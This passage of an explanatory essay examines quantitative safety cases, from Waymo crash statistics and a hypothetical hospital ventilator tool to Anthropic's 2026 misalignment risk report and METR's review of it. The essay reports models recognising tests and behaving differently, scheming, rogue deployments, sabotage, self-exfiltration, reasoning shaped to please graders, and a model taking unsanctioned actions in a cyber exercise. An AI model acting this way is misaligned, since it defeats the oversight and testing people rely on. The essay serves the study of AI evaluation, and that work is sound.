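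Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that Waymo's cars have no passengers for about half of their miles in California, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags opened fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the difference.

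Koopman's complaint about software is harder to dismiss. Waymo combines miles driven by many versions, and a bad update could make the next version much more dangerous. He suggests that companies restart the count after each major update. Waymo answers that dividing the miles would leave too little data for firm conclusions. But a restart looks feasible for serious injuries. By the rule of three, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human rate of 0.21 per million, and Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. A restart would not be feasible for deaths, which are much rarer and would therefore require far more miles.

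In January 2026, after about 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though Zipper notes that they were not directly responsible for either. That is too few crashes to show whether the cars were more or less deadly than human drivers. Waymo's rate was one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with an American average of about one death per 80 million, but two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The national rate in 2024, 1.20 per 100 million, is well inside that range.

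Waymo's total mileage has since come close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure only applies to a fleet with no deaths. A fleet with two fatal crashes, counted as one death each, would need to drive about 525 million miles in total, without a third fatal crash, to bring its upper bound down to 1.20. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

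The baseline for deaths is also less stable than these calculations suggest. The American rate was 1.73 in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, before rising again. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* compares the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. The rate at which passenger vehicles were involved in fatal crashes was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. On average, it was 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays. Waymo's published baseline adjusts for place but not for time of day, because the mileage records it uses are annual averages.

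All this evidence comes from cars already on the road. Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish whether a new version is safe enough to release. It relies on a safety case for that decision and uses the field data to check whether the case was right.

### When attackers choose the inputs

Ziosi and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards were developed for systems with a narrow purpose. A narrow system usually meets its difficult cases by chance. Patients don't choose their symptoms to mislead the ventilator tool, so the hospital can learn from a random sample of patients. But people who want a frontier model to help with a crime look for inputs that make its safeguards fail.

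Suppose a developer tries 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the model's failure rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also reuse it and share it, and the model's failure rate for that wording may be close to 100 percent.

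The developer can get more relevant evidence by paying skilled people to attack the model. If ten experts spend four weeks without getting past the safeguards, the result supports a claim about attackers with similar skill, time and access. It does not give a failure rate for all future inputs. A reviewer should therefore ask how much effort went into the attacks as well as how many attempts failed.

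### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A developer may also want to show that a model can't do something dangerous. But a model can fail a task because the test gave it poor instructions, too little time or no access to a useful tool. Developers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best. If elicitation is weak, a low score reflects the test setup more than what a determined user could achieve with the model.

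Test results also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 1 of every 100 tries. A developer that runs the task 10 times will see no success about 90 percent of the time. With 10 failures, it can claim only that the success rate per attempt is below 26 percent. A user who can make 500 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The developer therefore needs to report the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget with each score, and explain why real users would not have much more of any of these.

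### When the model recognises the test

Statistical bounds from testing hold only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A frontier model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an implausible scenario or an otherwise empty file system.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. The developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no misbehaviour. Only about 100 of those tests provided information about how the model acts when it believes the situation is real, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in that case is about 3 percent, not 0.3 percent. If the model recognised every test, the tests would give no upper bound. The developer can't solve this by running more tests of the same kind, and it usually doesn't know what share the model recognised.

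The same problem affects comparisons over time. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured a fall in scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This could mean that training made the model less inclined to scheme, or that it left the model's aims unchanged and taught it to recognise more than nine tests in ten. Developers can make tests more realistic, sample the model's behaviour in actual use, or read its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

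Because of these difficulties, evaluators combine test scores with other kinds of evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. It also received private information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

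This is a reasoned judgment, with no failure rate to compare with a numerical limit. It will probably also go out of date much faster than a crash rate. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so a developer could not rely on the March finding for the more capable agents it ran by the autumn.

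## Judging confidence and recording what risk remains

The ventilator trial found 3 injuries among 1,000 patients. The upper bound of almost 8 per 1,000 accounts for luck in the sample, but not for the possibility that the hospital is wrong to expect the same result in ordinary use. For instance, staff might have checked the advice more carefully than usual because they knew they were in a trial. The hospital therefore has to estimate the risk if its argument is sound and, separately, the chance that the argument is unsound.

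### The chance that the argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation has no serious flaw. To get the overall probability, they add the case in which it has one:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

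The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the risk of injury is 0.003 if the hospital's argument is sound, as in the trial, and the hospital is 95 percent sure that it is sound. If it is unsound, suppose the risk is 0.03, which is about what would happen if the check for old data failed and staff caught none of the tool's 30 dangerous recommendations. Then

P(harm) = 0.003 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.00285 + 0.0015 = 0.00435

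That is about 4.4 injuries per 1,000 patients instead of 3, so a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound raises the estimate by almost half. The estimate would reach the limit of 6 if that chance were about 11 percent. The 95 percent probability that the argument is sound is a judgment and is unrelated to the 95 percent confidence level of the upper bound.

The figure of 0.03 is the hardest to defend. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the real risk might be no higher than the hospital thought, or even lower if staff catch more mistakes in ordinary use than they did in drills. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can move an estimate in either direction. But when the calculated probability of a disaster is extremely low, almost any other figure would be higher.

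Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be even higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

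A key part of the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth by creating a strange form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step implies a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. Two researchers found one after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held even though the original argument was flawed.

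The illustrative safety case for a frontier model by Buhl and colleagues has the same problem. It sets a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, the yearly chance of such an event if it is unsound has to be below 2 in a million to stay within that limit. The developer would need a separate reason to believe that, because its main argument would already have failed.

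A second, independent argument can provide that reason. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. In case that theory was wrong, they also argued that if such black holes were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist. The hospital also has two arguments: one multiplies the number of dangerous recommendations by the share that staff miss, which gives 4 injuries per 1,000, and the other counts injuries in the trial. The trial could expose a mistake in the drills. But both arguments rest on data from the same hospital, so both could be wrong if next year's patients are different.

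### How doubt builds up

It is hard to be 95 percent sure of a whole argument. Suppose the hospital's argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, such as that the bedside monitors are accurate, and the hospital is 95 percent sure of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Replacing 0.95 with 0.6 in the formula raises the estimate to almost 14 injuries per 1,000, more than twice the limit. That estimate is too high, because several of the sub-claims could be slightly false without causing close to 30 injuries. Still, to be 95 percent sure that all ten are true, the hospital would have to be about 99.5 percent sure of each.

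The sub-claims are unlikely to be independent. If they all fail together, for example because the unit is badly short of staff, the chance that all ten are true is 95 percent, the same as for one. If no two ever fail at the same time, the ten 5 percent chances of failure add up to 50 percent, which leaves a 50 percent chance that all ten are true. Unless the hospital knows how the sub-claims are related, it can say only that the chance is between 50 and 95 percent.

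*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to a small part of a case based on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The main claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within 7 days. It rested on three supporting claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and withdrawing the model, and on four side-claims. For 95 percent confidence in the main claim, each of the seven components needed about 99.3 percent. Barrett and colleagues also tried lower figures, including 60 percent for detecting every new attack within a day. Confidence in the main claim was then about 20 percent if the components were independent, and the guaranteed minimum was zero.

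Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that when confidence is multiplied in this way, deleting a whole branch of the argument raises the result, because it removes a number below 1 from the multiplication. A developer could therefore improve its score by leaving out the hazard it was least sure about. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the remaining argument would no longer support its conclusion. That is true, but a reviewer would have to notice the gap.

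### Scores, networks and their critics

More elaborate methods represent how claims depend on one another. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects and enters probabilities for the possible combinations, and software calculates the rest. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from software testing. A faulty specification can cause errors in both the software and the standard testers judge it by, so the faulty software may pass. With the paper's invented numbers, incorrect software passed 33 percent of the time. Requiring strong evidence beforehand that testers could work from the specification lowered the figure to 13 percent. The ventilator tool could have a similar problem if the same clinicians labelled both the training and test records.

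In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of calculating confidence, five of which used Bayesian networks. They constructed examples in which nine of the 12 gave implausible results, and had no suitable worked example to adapt for the other three. In one example, they lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, and the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 percent. In another, the method rated the argument acceptable because good evidence about 20 hazards outweighed bad evidence about one. When they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the method rated the argument unacceptable, although the system had not changed.

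Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods was usually right, because most proposers had offered only an example with a plausible answer. A few odd results do not prove that a method is usually wrong, either. Graydon and Holloway also worry that readers will trust a number more than an equally uncertain verdict in words.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. A hazard analysis that deserved 0.1 percent confidence would fail that first check. By 2025 they had also stopped recommending multiplication for general use and proposed different rules for different kinds of step. When a step depends on a complete list of hazards, they multiply by confidence in the list, so a worthless list brings the result close to zero.

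This deals with the hazard example, but one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is also odd. Testing gives 95 percent confidence in a claim, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5 percent of 10 percent, so confidence rises to 99.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90 percent, their confidence that the two really are independent and sufficient, and get 89.5 percent. That is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, even though the tests would be no worse if the analysis turned out to share their weaknesses.

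### Searching for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby treat such numbers as secondary. They introduced their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing conventional safety cases struggle with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The method mainly tests whether the argument is "indefeasible", meaning that assessors have searched for defeaters thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

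The method requires every step to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This doesn't remove the uncertainty but moves it into side-claims, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete. The writer records each defeater and then refutes it, changes the system or the argument to deal with it, or assesses its risk and accepts it as a residual doubt.

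Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team writing the case search for defeaters first, then colleagues outside the team, and then outsiders, because people who build a case tend to look for reasons to believe it. They leave open whether refuting a defeater should make anyone more confident than they were before they thought of it. Deciding when to stop searching also takes judgment.

A strong argument lets engineers conclude more from the same test results. If they know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about a 50 percent chance of another *n* hours without one. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that if the engineers already have good grounds to be 95 percent sure that the system has no critical faults, the same record makes another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Aviation depends on this kind of reasoning, because testing alone would take about 115,000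 years to support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Frontier developers would find it hard to copy, because the engineers' prior confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network.

### Asking experts

Some questions have no useful data, such as how quickly criminals will learn to use a new model. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried this but replaced the experts with 50 copies of a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each copy estimated how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. The group's estimate was 71 percent for the possibility that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, between 62 and 73 percent for six of the others, and 19 percent for the possibility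 that a model might scheme to hide its abilities from testers.

The answers varied little when Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times. The method was also better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on a set of forecasting questions they had selected. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts. Whoever makes the estimates, it would help to include some quantities the developer can measure later, such as the share of wrong advice that staff miss in the next drill, to check how good the estimates were.

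### The residual-risk record

A single confidence score would not tell the hospital which doubts to work on. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and use them mainly to compare arguments. The hospital therefore also needs a written record of the risks and doubts that remain. Suppose that 167 of the 1,000 trial patients were aged 70 or over, and that two of the three injuries were in this group. The record might look like this:

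| Status | Risk or doubt | Owner | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured and accepted | Late advice: 40 of the 1,000 trial patients spent about an extra day on the ventilator, but the average time was no longer than before | Head of intensive care | 30 June 2027 |
| Bounded but uncertain | Early removal: 3 injuries per 1,000 patients in the trial, but the true rate could be almost 8 | Medical director | 31 March 2027 |
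| Bounded but uncertain | Early removal at age 70 or over: 2 injuries among 167 patients, but the true rate could be about 37 per 1,000 | Medical director | 31 March 2027 |
| Doubt left open | Staff may check the advice less carefully after months in which it is nearly always right | Senior nurse | 28 February 2027 |
| Not examined | Whether the tool makes more mistakes for some ethnic groups | The company's safety lead | 31 January 2027 |
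| Not examined | Whether an intruder could alter the data from the monitors | Head of IT security | 31 January 2027 |

The last two rows have no figure because nobody has investigated those risks, and the hospital should not enter "low" for them. Each owner should be a named person with the authority to act, such as the medical director, who can withdraw the tool. The review should come sooner if the assumptions behind an entry change. Buhl and colleagues include such a trigger in their illustrative case, which allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt a model and connect it to other software. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

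Small doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred would not be, so someone has to track the total. They also hold that a doubt is not residual if its risk exceeds the threshold for concern. By that rule, the hospital cannot simply accept a possible rate of almost 8 injuries per 1,000 when its limit is 6.

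Some doubts about frontier models are very hard to assess. Barrett and colleagues point out that if a developer doubts that its monitoring would catch a new kind of attack in time, it has to estimate the harm from attacks nobody has imagined yet. They suggest relying more on resilience, which means arguing that the harm would be tolerable even if an attack took the developer by surprise. This is sensible, but the developer would still need evidence that the harm would be tolerable.

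### If the criterion has not been met

The trial did not settle whether the ventilator tool meets the limit. The hospital could run more tests, but a trial large enough to give a good tool a fair chance of passing would take more than three years. A larger sample would also not address the rows that nobody has examined.

Among the 833 trial patients under 70 there was one injury, which gives an upper bound of 5.7 per 1,000, just inside the limit. This could support limiting use to patients under 70, but the bound is too optimistic if the hospital picked this group after seeing the results. Anyone who divides patients by age, sex, diagnosis and time of day will probably find some group that looks safe by luck. Unless the hospital had planned the comparison in advance, it should treat the result as a reason to run a new trial with patients under 70.

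The hospital could instead continue with a further supervised trial, in which a second clinician checks every recommendation and the hospital decides beforehand how many injuries would end the trial. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach to new aircraft, where the first few months need less assurance than the lifetime of the whole fleet and operating experience gradually builds the rest. Three months would cover about 250 patients, so even a rate of 8 injuries per 1,000 patients would mean about 2 injuries. The result would apply only to supervised use, because removing the second clinician changes the system.

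The committee that set the limit could also revise it for a good reason, such as better data on how often clinicians make harmful errors without the tool. But a new limit of 8, adopted just after a trial with an upper bound of almost 8, would look like an excuse. The committee should publish the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change, and the company should still have no vote.

Finally, the hospital could decide not to release the tool. If the tool's true rate is 3 per 1,000, half the clinicians' own rate, that decision would mean about 3 more injuries a year. For this hospital, a supervised trial limited to patients under 70 seems the best choice. It would keep the tool away from the patients it seems most likely to harm, and the medical director could stop the trial at the second injury.

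## Having the case challenged: Anthropic's 2026 risk report and its reviewers

The medical director can stop the hospital's next trial, but the hospital's staff and its supplier wrote the safety case and the record of remaining doubts. Outside reviewers may notice what the staff and supplier missed, but their review helps only if they read the evidence closely and someone is required to act on their findings. The loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 shows how badly a review can fail when neither condition is met.

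### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a very hot pipe. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

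Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, while giving the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard from the hot pipe as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without having read BAE's reports. He traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

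QinetiQ was a separate company, so it would have passed most formal tests of independence. Its independence did not help, because the company did not read what it was supposed to check. Staff in the ventilator example could easily adopt the same attitude after a year in which the tool had injured nobody.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with less of the work contracted out. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", presumably because calling a document a "safety case" presupposes that the system is safe.

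### Does a safety case invite bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

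The Nimrod accident is consistent with Leveson's complaint but doesn't prove it. The people involved trusted the aircraft before anyone started the safety case, and they might have overlooked the fire hazard under any other system. Somebody also has to decide eventually whether a system is safe enough to use, and will need reasons for that decision. The better reply to Leveson is to have someone look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby call these reasons defeaters and require a search for them, though the search is less likely to work if the people doing it also wrote the argument.

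Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises a different objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He argues that if very powerful AI arrives within about four years, developers probably won't manage to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. The research would not be ready, and a company with competitors close behind would be reluctant to stop and wait for it. Even an excellent reviewer could only confirm that the safety case falls short.

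Nobody has yet published a frontier safety case that would refute Greenblatt. But a case that fails to establish a very low risk can still be useful, because outsiders can see from it which assumptions the developer is relying on. It becomes harmful if people treat it as assurance that the risk is very low.

### Dissent reports and vetoes at OpenAI

OpenAI has more or less conceded the point about rigour. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI still thinks developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This partly answers the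 complaint by Feakins and colleagues that frontier safety cases start only when a model is finished.

The journalist 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the guidelines also require another staff member to challenge the case in a "dissent report", looking for holes and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI intends to consider this when assessing their performance. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it.

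The dissent report answers Leveson directly by making it somebody's job to find fault. It will work better if the writer comes from outside the training team and does not depend on its leaders for promotion. The individual veto is stronger than a vote, in which five colleagues who want to continue could outvote one worried scientist. But everyone with a veto works for a company that profits from the run. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them, so there was no record yet of anyone using a veto.

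A hospital could commission its own dissent report at very little cost. It might ask a senior nurse from another intensive care unit to spend a week writing the best case against the ventilator tool, and require the company to answer in writing before the next trial starts.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing its reasoning and inviting outside criticism. It started with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by the evaluation group METR. METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review.

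The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It assesses the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers only misalignment that could lead to catastrophe, and it lists eight ways a model might cause one. A model could hold back its effort on safety research or actively sabotage that research. It could help later misaligned models by hiding flaws in code or corrupting their training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine another AI developer or a major government.

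The argument about these dangers has eight claims, which do not correspond one to one to the eight routes:

| Claim | What Anthropic asserts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low |
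| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low |

"Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain it. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment only with particular ones.

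### How the claims combine

Anthropic divides the total risk into parts and adds them up. Claims 2 to 6 concern misalignment that arises naturally and does harm by one of the eight routes. Claim 7 covers any other route, and Claim 8 covers people who deliberately make a model misaligned. For each kind of natural misalignment, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that nothing stops it

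The following figures are invented to show how the sum behaves. They treat the harm as the chance of one catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Chance it would then cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it | Chance nothing stops it | Catastrophes per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 4 in 10 | 20 |
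| Unknown, context-dependent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 5 |

Pervasive misalignment makes up 20 of the 26, even though it is the least likely kind. A pervasively misaligned model would be very dangerous, and Anthropic is only moderately confident of stopping it, so the argument depends on such misalignment being very unlikely. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with Claim 3.

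Claim 1 doesn't appear in the sum, but most of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and didn't find it, which is good evidence only if its models couldn't have hidden it. Suppose Anthropic initially thought there was a 5 percent chance of severe pervasive misalignment, and its tests would detect it 80 percent of the time. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 1 percent. If the model could hide misalignment well enough that the tests would detect it only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 4 percent.

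A model that could hide its aims from tests could probably evade the safeguards too, so several claims that look like separate layers of protection would fail together. Suppose the chance that pervasive misalignment exists were 4 in 100 instead of 1 in 100, and the chance that nothing stops it were 9 in 10 instead of 4 in 10. Pervasive misalignment would then contribute 180 catastrophes per 10,000 cases instead of 20. The total would be about seven times as high because one claim outside the sum was false.

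### What "low" means

Readers attach very different numbers to words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", so two people could accept every claim in the report and still disagree about the size of the risk. "Low" here describes expected harm. It does not mean that misaligned behaviour is rare, since Anthropic has seen its models misbehave and counts known misalignment as present. "Somewhat likely to be prevented", in Claim 6, leaves a considerable chance of failure.

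The wording is also stronger in Claim 3 ("very unlikely") than in any of the four claims beneath it. In two of them, severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's assessment of the new models' behaviour. In the other two it is only "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models and on how Anthropic trained the new models.

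Four weaker statements can legitimately support a stronger one. If four independent lines of evidence each halved the odds of misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But the evidence from earlier models and from the behavioural assessment depends on the same assumption, that researchers would have noticed severe misalignment. If that assumption is wrong, Anthropic has counted much the same mistake twice.

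In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered similar dangers under the heading of sabotage and rated the risk "very low". In August the company raised the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most of the coverage led with this change. Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change therefore seems to reflect less confidence in the argument as well as more capable models, and is not a measured increase in risk. The ratings are also only loosely comparable because Anthropic reorganised the argument between editions.

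Anthropic admits four limitations. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The models' abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as the models get larger. The first three limitations could make misalignment harder to detect, so they cast doubt on Claim 1 and everything that depends on it.

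### Which steps hold

Claim 2 has the most direct support, because researchers can examine misbehaviour they have already seen. Anthropic found this behaviour concerning but not catastrophic, and thought the models were mostly trying too hard to finish their tasks. However, it published the report on 14 August without reviewing the transcripts of an important incident that the UK AI Security Institute had made public ten days earlier.

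The institute had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 10 to 36 percent. The institute had given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Claim 2 is about catastrophic harm, so the incident doesn't refute it. But Anthropic should have examined the incident before judging the harm from known misalignment, or delayed the judgment.

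Claim 3 would have been easier to defend if it had said "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely". The deliberately misaligned models in the experiments behaved badly in obvious ways, which is somewhat reassuring, but the results are weak evidence about how a model that has learned to be subtle would behave. Anthropic itself became less sure of this argument after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The claim about training also has problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists several of Anthropic's own disclosures, including that it trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model that learns that graders read its reasoning may learn to write what they like to see, and researchers would then lose one of their better ways of finding hidden aims.

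Claim 4 follows the same pattern as Claim 3, but its evidence is weaker because misalignment that appears only with certain inputs is easier to miss. It also has one argument that does not depend on detecting misalignment. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to get many difficult steps right, and Anthropic judged that its current models could not. This argument is strong for the models of July 2026 and would apply equally to pervasive misalignment, but it will weaken as models become more capable.

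Claim 5 works best when a model has to misbehave many times to do serious harm. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of detection, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of exposing the model at least once. A single irreversible act has only a 20 percent chance of detection, and a model that knows where people are looking could make all ten attempts somewhere else. Anthropic is right to treat irreversible harms separately, but its confidence about them can't come from repeated chances of detection.

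Any claim about safeguards also depends on their being switched on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in the same document that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Biological weapons are a different threat from misalignment, but the lapse is a good reason to be less sure that safeguards operate as their designers describe.

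Claim 7 is hard to support at all. Anthropic essentially argues that it thought carefully and found no other important routes to catastrophe. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues has much the same gap, since it puts every unforeseen attack under one claim. Claim 8 relies partly on the technical difficulty of building a hidden flaw into a model without detection, which is plausible. It also relies on few people having a motive to do so, which is unconvincing because a government or a company insider could gain a great deal from secretly controlling a model that writes much of the world's software.

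Claim 6 is the most limited claim and probably the easiest to accept. The overall rating of "low" seems reasonable for the July models, but mainly because of what they could not do. The evidence that they were trustworthy is much weaker.

Anthropic also included a review by Claude, its own model. An AI reviewer may spot inconsistencies that people miss in a document this long. But a model with hidden aims would have a reason to approve an argument that models like it have no hidden aims, so this review can't count as independent support for the conclusion.

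### METR agrees for different reasons

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar view for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

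The disagreement matters more than the agreement because it affects how long the rating will last. If training made the models trustworthy, the same training might work on the next model. But if the models were safe because they weren't capable enough, the safety case rests on an inability argument, which gets weaker as models improve. Two reviewers who both rate the risk "low" in July can therefore draw opposite conclusions about a stronger model in December.

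Jurkovic and colleagues reached this verdict using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions before publication. But because Anthropic had a veto, readers could not be sure that it would have allowed the publication of a review that rejected the rating.

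The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to withhold details of their security, but here someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. A developer can avoid this by stating, next to each redaction, whether the missing material makes its case stronger or weaker.

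### Reviews of automated research

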